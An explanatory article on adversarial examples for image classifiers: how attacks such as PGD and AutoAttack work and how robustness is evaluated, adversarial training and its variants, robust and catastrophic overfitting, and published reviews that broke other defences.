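# Adversarial training as a defence against adversarial examples, compared with stochastic relaxation and noisy activations

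## What is an adversarial example, and how is a defence tested?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the usual illustration, a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then mislabels it after an attacker adds a faint pattern to the pixels. The two pictures can look identical to a person, according to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). The US standards agency NIST (2025) reports that by 2004 researchers were already studying spammers' tricks against simple linear filters. Interest in adversarial examples for neural networks dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), which found that hardly perceptible changes could fool deep image classifiers, and that the same change could also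 fool a second network trained on different data.

Adversarial training, widely treated as the leading defence, generates adversarial examples while the network is learning and trains it to label them correctly. This makes the network harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Stochastic relaxation instead replaces some fixed computation in the network with a random one, most often by adding noise to the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Comparing the two requires a trustworthy test, and such tests have been scarce. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers had broken most published defences soon after they appeared, and they blamed much of this on weak evaluations.

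### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns one score, or logit, per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A 32 by 32 colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1.

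The loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, measures how wrong the network is during training, where $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is the correct label. The common choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is close to 0 when $p_y$ is close to 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0. Training uses an algorithm called backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

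An attacker also uses backpropagation, but keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$. This input gradient has one entry for each of the 3,072 colour values, and each measures how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Computing the gradient takes about as much computation as one training step on one image, so anyone who has the weights can easily find which way to change every pixel to raise the loss.

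Most of the experiments use three collections of labelled images:

- CIFAR-10 has 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, with 10,000 images set aside for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes.
- ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

The share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly is its clean accuracy.

### How large a change counts as small

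Take an image $x$ that the network classifies correctly as $y$. In the definition of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the altered image $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

For an adversarial example, the prediction is wrong, the perturbation $\delta$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, and the result is still a valid image, where $d$ is the number of colour values. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only with a specified norm, which measures the size of $\delta$. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

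The customary budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fixed these values for *RobustBench*, their public ranking of defences. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by 8 levels, about 3% of the range. On a 32 by 32 image this usually looks like faint, blotchy grain. An L2 budget of 0.5 limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can move all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each, or a single value by half its range. An L-infinity perturbation that uses its full 8 levels everywhere has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Each budget therefore allows perturbations that the other forbids, and robustness under one does not guarantee robustness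 under the other.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why a change as small as 8 levels per input value can fool a network. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts each of $n$ values by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the small effects add up, and the sum moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, that is about $96m$. If the sign of each shift is random instead, the effects mostly cancel, and if the weights are of similar size the sum typically moves by only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about $1.7m$. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for the same thing to happen. The calculation also shows why a network can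 withstand random noise and still fail under an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

These budgets are meant to be small enough to leave an image's true class unchanged, but at 8/255 this is only roughly true. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked the most robust CIFAR-10 model they could train, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label those altered images. By the team's criterion, 727 no longer fitted their original label, because some showed no clear object and others looked convincingly like something else. The team estimated that people would correctly label about 90% of the full attacked test set. This figure is rough because the only human labellers were three team members, but a perfect score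 at 8/255 is probably not a sensible target.

Another objection is that real attackers do not measure norms. NIST describes a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are a poor match for real threats, but defend their use by arguing that a model that fails under such a narrow attack will almost certainly fail under broader ones.

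### What the attacker knows, and what each attack computes

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, the changes the attacker may make, and what the attacker knows. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and the defence and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs.

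Carlini and colleagues insist on a rule from cryptography, that a defence should be evaluated on the assumption that the attacker knows how it works. The defence may still keep fresh random numbers secret, provided the attacker may know the distribution they come from, so a network that draws new noise for every prediction satisfies the rule. They also ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence, since an off-the-shelf attack may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

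| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attack optimises |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | Weights and gradients | Raises the loss in a single step that uses the whole budget |
| PGD (projected gradient descent) | Weights and gradients | Raises the loss over many small steps within the budget |
| Carlini-Wagner | Weights and gradients | Looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong class |
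| Square Attack | The model's class scores | Lowers the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, by random trial |
| Transfer attack | Another model for the same task | Raises the other model's loss, then reuses the image on the target |

FGSM, from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, computes $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. It moves every colour value by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This is the best possible attack on a linear model with two classes. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a single long step can fail to find an adversarial example.

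PGD takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, for instance 2/255, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest allowed point. For L-infinity, the projection clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. For L2, the attack usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks $\delta$ to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer than that.

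The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. It does not take a budget and look for damage; it asks how little change would suffice. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta),$$

where $g$ is the amount by which the attacker's chosen class trails the highest-scoring other class, and is 0 once the chosen class leads. A search over the constant $c$ finds a value just large enough for the attack to succeed, which keeps the change small. The result is a distance for each image, and one gets an accuracy from it by counting the images whose distance exceeds the budget. There is a trap in the terminology. Many later papers take only the score-difference part, use it as the loss inside PGD, and label the result "CW". Mądry and colleagues did this, and their CW figures are for a fixed budget.

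*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needs no gradients. Its L-infinity version starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, at plus or minus the full budget. It then repeatedly changes the values in a random square patch and sends the image to the model. It keeps the change if the correct class's lead has shrunk and discards it otherwise. The patches get smaller as the search goes on.

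A transfer attack may need no queries to the target. The attacker trains a substitute model on the same task, runs a white-box attack on the substitute, and sends the resulting images to the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended this procedure to several quite different kinds of model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the two models and the data.

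A network's measured accuracy under attack can depend heavily on which attack is used. Mądry and colleagues tested one of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with several attacks, all at 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. PGD examples made on an independently trained copy of the network reduced accuracy to 64.2%, and those made on a copy trained only on ordinary images reduced it to 86.0%. Reporting only this last result would make the network seem almost unaffected by adversarial examples.

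### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation of a 3,072-number input, and Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. Papers instead report the share of images for which an attack found no adversarial example. Such an example may still exist, so the reported figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Running further attacks can lower the figure but not raise it, provided that an image counts as misclassified whenever any attack succeeds on it.

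Defensive distillation retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but new attacks by Carlini and Wagner succeeded against it every time.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to make such surprises rarer by standardising the search. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so users don't need to tune them and can't tune them badly. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other pushes towards chosen wrong classes with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The other two are FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack. Normally, each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. On a public CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, the four attacks run separately left accuracies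 of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%. Together they left 44.04%, because they succeed on partly different images. The previously reported figure was 47.04%.

That correction is small compared with some others. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one of them, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. One CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30% still scored 79.67% under the cross-entropy version of PGD, so it looked almost perfectly robust. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy to 47.99%, and the full ensemble reduced it to 40.22%. PGD had failed because the model's scores were so large that $p_y$ was almost exactly 1, and the computer rounded the gradient of the loss to zero at nearly every pixel. Dividing all the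 scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the attack work again. This problem is called gradient masking, where the defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a good warning sign of gradient masking, since the white-box attacker has strictly more information and should do at least as well.

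All these figures measure empirical robustness, which is accuracy against the attacks that someone has run. Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. One way to obtain it is randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy that is often far below the empirical figure.

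AutoAttack is still a standard test in 2026, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) credits to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench, which relies on AutoAttack, the most widely used benchmark of its kind. But Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it is most likely to be inadequate for randomised defences. Their predictions for the same image can differ between runs, so the definition of robust accuracy needs adjusting, and the noise disturbs the gradients and scores that the attacks rely on. Croce and colleagues excluded randomised classifiers from RobustBench for these reasons. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random runs before each attack step. For defences that clean up images with a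 diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites evidence that PGD with EOT is a more effective test than AutoAttack.

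## How does adversarial training work?

Ordinary training searches for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training searches for weights that give a low average loss on the worst version of each image that the perturbation budget allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

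The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over images and their labels. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most with the weights fixed. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep even that loss low. If training could bring the average of this worst-case loss close to zero, almost no image would have an adversarial example within the budget. For deep networks, the average stays well above zero. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for these networks, so every practical method approximates it.

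### A linear case with an exact answer

A linear classifier with two classes is simple enough to solve by hand. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of the score $w \cdot x$. The margin, $y\,(w \cdot x)$, is positive when the prediction is correct, and the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, falls as the margin grows. The worst perturbation is therefore the one that lowers the margin most, which for a linear model is the FGSM step, $\delta = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The margin becomes

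$$y\,(w \cdot x) - \varepsilon \|w\|_1,$$

where the L1 norm $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

With $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $x = (0.3, 0.1, 0.2)$ and the label $+1$, the margin on the clean input is $0.6 - 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6$, and the loss is about 0.44. The L1 norm of $w$ is 3.5, so a perturbation budget of 0.1 can reduce the margin by up to 0.35. The worst input is $(0.2, 0.2, 0.1)$, where the margin is 0.25 and the loss is about 0.58. At a budget of 0.2, the worst-case margin is $0.6 - 0.7 = -0.1$, and the classifier gets the example wrong.

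Adversarial training now updates the weights on the worst input at budget 0.1. Gradient descent adds $\eta s\,(x+\delta)$ to the weights, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s = 1/(1+e^{0.25}) \approx 0.44$. With $\eta = 1$ the new weights are about $(2.09, -0.91, 0.54)$, and the worst-case loss falls from 0.576 to 0.559. Since $\delta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ here, the update has two parts. The first, $\eta s x$, is the ordinary training update, except for the value of $s$. The second, $-\eta s \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, pulls every weight towards zero. Large weights help the classifier separate the classes but also let the attacker change its output more, and adversarial training penalises them in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

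### Why training can use the gradient at the worst image

The update above treated $\delta$ as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights and changes when they do. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, justifies this. If the loss is smooth in the weights and exactly one perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

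A small change in the weights may shift $\delta^*$ slightly, but that shift has no first-order effect on the loss, because $\delta^*$ already maximised it. So the trainer can find the worst-case image, treat it as fixed, and take an ordinary training step on it.

Deep networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions. Their loss has kinks, which probably matter little because training almost never lands exactly on one. A more awkward problem is that several perturbations may tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues stated that stepping against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course at the Swiss university EPFL, gives a one-line counterexample:

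$$\max_{\delta \in [-1,1]} \theta\delta = |\theta|.$$

At $\theta = 0$, every $\delta$ attains the maximum. If we choose $\delta = 1$, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is 1, so gradient descent makes $\theta$ negative. Then $\delta = -1$ becomes the worst perturbation, and the worst-case loss $|\theta|$ rises, however small the step. The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, but its next step, that the loss therefore falls in the opposite direction, can fail when several perturbations tie for the maximum.

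Latorre and colleagues proposed combining the gradients from several adversarial examples into a step that does lower the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, their method improved robustness faster than the standard method early in training. But the standard method did better on networks with the usual components (ReLU activations and batch normalisation), and they could not explain why. So far, there is no practical reason to abandon the simple update, despite the flaw in the theory.

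The theorem also assumes that the attack finds the true maximum, whereas PGD finds a local one. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at clearly different perturbations, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This suggests that one run of PGD usually reaches about as high a loss as a gradient method can. The experiment can't rule out rare, much worse perturbations that gradient methods miss.

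The defender cares about wrong predictions, but the attack in the inner problem maximises cross-entropy, and the two can disagree. Cevher's example has four classes, with the correct one first. One perturbation gives the probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0), and another gives (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25). Only the first perturbation fools the network, but the second has the higher cross-entropy, about 1.35 against 0.71.

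### One training iteration, step by step

With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, one iteration of PGD adversarial training goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of labelled training images, typically 128.
2. For each image, draw every entry of $\delta$ at random between $-8/255$ and $8/255$.
3. Run the network forward on $x+\delta$, then backpropagate the loss to the image.
4. Take one PGD step of size $2/255$ and project the result back into the budget.
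5. Do steps 3 and 4 seven times in all.
6. Run the network forward on the finished images with their original labels, backpropagate the loss to the weights, and update the weights using the average gradient over the batch.

The network never trains on the clean images. Each update changes the weights, so the trainer then discards the perturbations, which were worst cases for the old weights. The search for a perturbation starts from a new random point each time an image comes up, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running several starts per image within one iteration.

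Steps 3 and 6 each need one forward and one backward pass through the network. With seven attack steps, each weight update therefore takes eight pairs of passes, compared with one in ordinary training. With ten attack steps, another common setting, it takes eleven. This is consistent with the remark by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

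The network also needs enough capacity. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image, although they learned to classify well under ordinary training.

### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

PGD adversarial training has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up in exchange for robustness, apart from the budget itself. Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES, the best-known variant, to provide one. They started by splitting the robust error, the share of images that some allowed perturbation can make the classifier get wrong:

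$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}.$$

The natural error counts images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error counts images that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

Both terms are counts of mistakes, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly, so Zhang and colleagues replaced each with a smooth upper bound. For the natural error, the bound is an ordinary training loss. For the boundary error, suppose there are two classes and the classifier predicts the sign of a score $f(x)$. A boundary error requires some allowed $x'$ for which $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ differ in sign, or $f(x')$ is zero, so that $f(x)f(x') \le 0$. If $\phi$ is a decreasing, non-negative function that is at least 1 at zero, such as $\log_2(1+e^{-z})$, then $\phi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)$ is at least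 1 for that $x'$, for any positive $\lambda$. The largest value of this expression over all allowed $x'$ is therefore an upper bound on the boundary error, and it changes smoothly enough to train on.

With many classes, the usual form of the TRADES loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $p(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities and $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Suppose the network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. The clean loss is about 0.11 and the divergence about 0.23. With $\beta = 6$, a common choice, the second term contributes about 1.36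 and dominates the update, even though both predictions are correct.

The parameter $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises divergence between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Zhang and colleagues trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\beta$ and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD, using a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). At $\beta = 0.1$, clean accuracy was 91.31% and accuracy under attack was 26.53%. The corresponding figures were 87.01% and 44.68% at $\beta = 1$, and 81.72% and 50.64% at $\beta = 5$. A very large $\beta$ favours a network whose output barely depends on the image, since a constant prediction has no divergence.

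A TRADES iteration is much like the one above, but the attack maximises the divergence instead of the loss on the label. The attack starts at a tiny random offset from the clean image, because the divergence is at its minimum at the clean image itself and its gradient there is zero. The weight update needs passes on both the clean and the perturbed images, which brings the total to about twelve forward-backward pairs for ten attack steps. The divergence term does not use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

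### Robust overfitting

Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% accuracy under PGD for TRADES on CIFAR-10, against 47.04% for the earlier model from Mądry's group. Much of that gap came from when training stopped. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) used plain PGD adversarial training but kept the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) instead of the last, and reached 57.7% under the same 20-step attack. When they ran TRADES to the end of its schedule, its accuracy under attack fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4%.

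The underlying problem is called robust overfitting. An ordinary network can usually keep training long after it fits its training images perfectly without getting worse on new ones. In adversarial training, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines. On CIFAR-10, this accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, continued training reduced it from 37.3% to 14.5%. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports severe robust overfitting at large perturbation limits such as 8/255, and much less at 2/255.

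The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured accuracy under attack on them during training, and kept the checkpoint that scored best. Its accuracy under attack on the test set was 53.1%, almost the same as the 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen using the test set itself. They also tried penalising large weights and altering the training images by masking out patches or blending pairs of images. None beat early stopping on its own. Combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier raised accuracy under attack to 59.8%.

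Later remedies change the training itself. One of them, BETA, addresses the mismatch between maximising cross-entropy and causing wrong predictions. For each wrong class, it searches for the perturbation that gives that class the largest lead over the correct one, then trains on the perturbation with the largest lead overall. In Cevher's figures for CIFAR-10, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 46.7% at the best checkpoint to 39.9% at the last with standard PGD training, and from 45.7% to 45.4% with ten-step BETA. BETA nearly eliminated the decline but did not raise the peak, and it needs a separate attack for each of the nine wrong classes. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) blends the weights from successive epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and also reports nearly equal results at the best and final checkpoints.

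Keeping a running average of the weights has become a standard part of adversarial training. After every batch, the average keeps 99.95% of its old value and takes 0.05% from the current weights, so it reflects roughly the last 2,000 batches, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty training methods on the same small network. PGD adversarial training scored 44.33% under AutoAttack without weight averaging and 50.49% with it. Both runs already used early stopping, so the benefit of averaging in this comparison went well beyond that of choosing a good point to stop training.

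### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack, so the obvious way to reduce it is to use fewer steps. FGSM uses only one, which leaves two pairs of passes per iteration. One step would be enough if the loss were linear within the budget, as in the worked example. At small budgets, the loss is often nearly linear.

Training on FGSM examples failed at a perturbation size of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network this way, and it scored 90.3% on clean images, 95.1% on FGSM examples and 0.0% on PGD examples. The network had learned to recognise the narrow set of patterns that FGSM produces. Free adversarial training, from 2019, saves computation by using one backward pass for both the weight update and the attack. It repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up.

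In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter revived single-step training by adding a random start before the FGSM step. They also described how such training can fail through catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes more robust for many epochs, then within an epoch or so its accuracy under PGD drops almost to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. This differs from robust overfitting in being sudden and nearly total, and in leaving the network robust to the attack used in training. The random start only postponed the collapse, which returned at larger perturbation budgets. A later penalty called GradAlign prevented it by keeping the input gradients at nearby points aligned, but required roughly three times the compute of FGSM training.

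de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a cheaper remedy, N-FGSM. It first adds uniform noise $\eta$, drawn between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ for each value, and then takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image:

$$x' = x + \eta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big).$$

N-FGSM does not clip the perturbed image back to the budget. With a budget of 8/255, a training image can therefore move by up to 24 levels per value, three times what the attacker may use at test time. Earlier methods clipped, which could undo the attack. If the noise has already moved a value to $+\varepsilon$ and the FGSM step adds another $\varepsilon$, clipping removes the whole step and leaves only noise. De Jorge and colleagues found that clipping lowered robustness, and that without clipping, the larger noise was essential for avoiding collapse. Their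 plots of the loss around an image also looked smoother after N-FGSM training, as they did with GradAlign, so the noise seems to keep the loss close enough to linear for a single step to work. The noise is added to the input, and only during training, so the finished network is deterministic.

Researchers are still studying why the collapse happens. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every few dozen batches during plain FGSM training. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, with most of the drop occurring over just 75 batches. In a similar run, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the 100 batches in which robustness collapsed. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, while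 accuracy under PGD fell by about three quarters, so training had almost no gradient to pull the weights back. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network associates a particular trigger pattern with an output. The two accounts may well be compatible, since one describes how the weights move and the other describes what the network has learned.

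Pan's method corrects the drift by resetting the weights to their running average, which kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. It does this when accuracy on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best. Combined with a stronger single-step method, the reset gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and none of four runs collapsed, compared with two of four without the reset. Four runs is a small sample, and Pan calculates that the true collapse rate with the reset could still be as high as 53%. The reset failed to rescue plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

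Pan and Yao compare how well the methods that need less computation perform as of 2026. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, using a small network (ResNet-18) trained for 100 epochs without extra data.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
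| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| Free adversarial training | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 s |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 s |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 s |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps each run's best checkpoint, which can come from before a collapse. The random-start method's score varied by more than five points between runs. N-FGSM nearly matches GradAlign in about a third of the time. LIET, a 2025 single-step method that withholds label information during part of training, comes within half a point of PGD with weight averaging in little more than a third of the time. Pan and Yao helped to develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful. Multi-step training keeps a small lead in accuracy on this dataset, but its main advantage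 is now reliability. The much higher scores on public rankings come largely from bigger networks and millions of synthetic training images.

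## Why is adversarial training treated as the leading defence?

Adversarial training is treated as the leading defence mainly because it kept most of its measured robustness under attacks that broke nearly every rival, and because networks trained this way fill the top of the RobustBench ranking. Researchers still call adversarial training the most effective defence, as Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) do in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*. The attack results and the ranking are both good evidence, but they include little testing of networks with noisy activations.

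### Nine defences in 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the review's term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, each under the original paper's own threat model.

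Obfuscated gradients came from three sources. Some defences included a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others made random choices at prediction time, so a gradient from one run described only that run. A few passed the image through such a long computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. Athalye and colleagues handled missing gradients by introducing backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. They used EOT for randomness, and rewrote the problem using different variables for long computations.

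Thermometer encoding shows how BPDA works. This defence replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. When its designers attacked it with a method built for such codes, the defence kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's steps with smooth ramps in the backward pass only, and accuracy fell to 0%.

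The review broke six defences completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%. The seventh, Defense-GAN, replaces an image with a similar one from a generative model, and it kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits. The two defences whose claims held up were both forms of adversarial training. The PGD-trained network from Mądry's group scored 47% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, in line with its published results. The other, cascade adversarial training, trains a network partly on adversarial examples made against an earlier network. Its reported accuracy was only 16% at a budget of 0.015, where PGD adversarial training scores over 70%. The PGD-trained network was therefore the only one of the nine defences with both a strong result on CIFAR-10 and a claim that held up.

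One reason it held up is that PGD adversarial training leaves an ordinary network behind. Nothing stands between the attacker and the gradient, so a standard attack works as intended and gives a fairly honest measurement. Athalye and colleagues listed several warning signs of a defence that merely obstructs the attack:

- A single-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient methods find none.
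- A larger perturbation budget does not help the attacker.
- An attack with no budget at all still fails on some images.

The last sign is the easiest to interpret because an attacker with no limit on the size of the perturbation can replace the whole image, so any remaining accuracy must come from a failure of the attack. Mądry and colleagues had run all of the review's checks in their original evaluation.

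Later attacks have lowered the accuracy by only a few more percentage points. In April 2026, the lowest accuracy that RobustBench listed for the group's public model was still 44.04%, measured with AutoAttack.

### Thirteen more in 2020

By 2020, nearly every paper on a new defence included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences. They contacted the team behind each defence beforehand, and all but one replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

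Most of the failures had ordinary causes. One defence trained a group of networks to make usefully different predictions, and its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% at a perturbation budget of 0.01. The original attack had used only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%, and adding a different kind of attack eventually lowered it to 0%. Another defence, based on error-correcting codes, fell from a reported 57% to under 5%, largely because Tramèr and colleagues attacked it without a logarithm step that had made the gradients numerically unstable.

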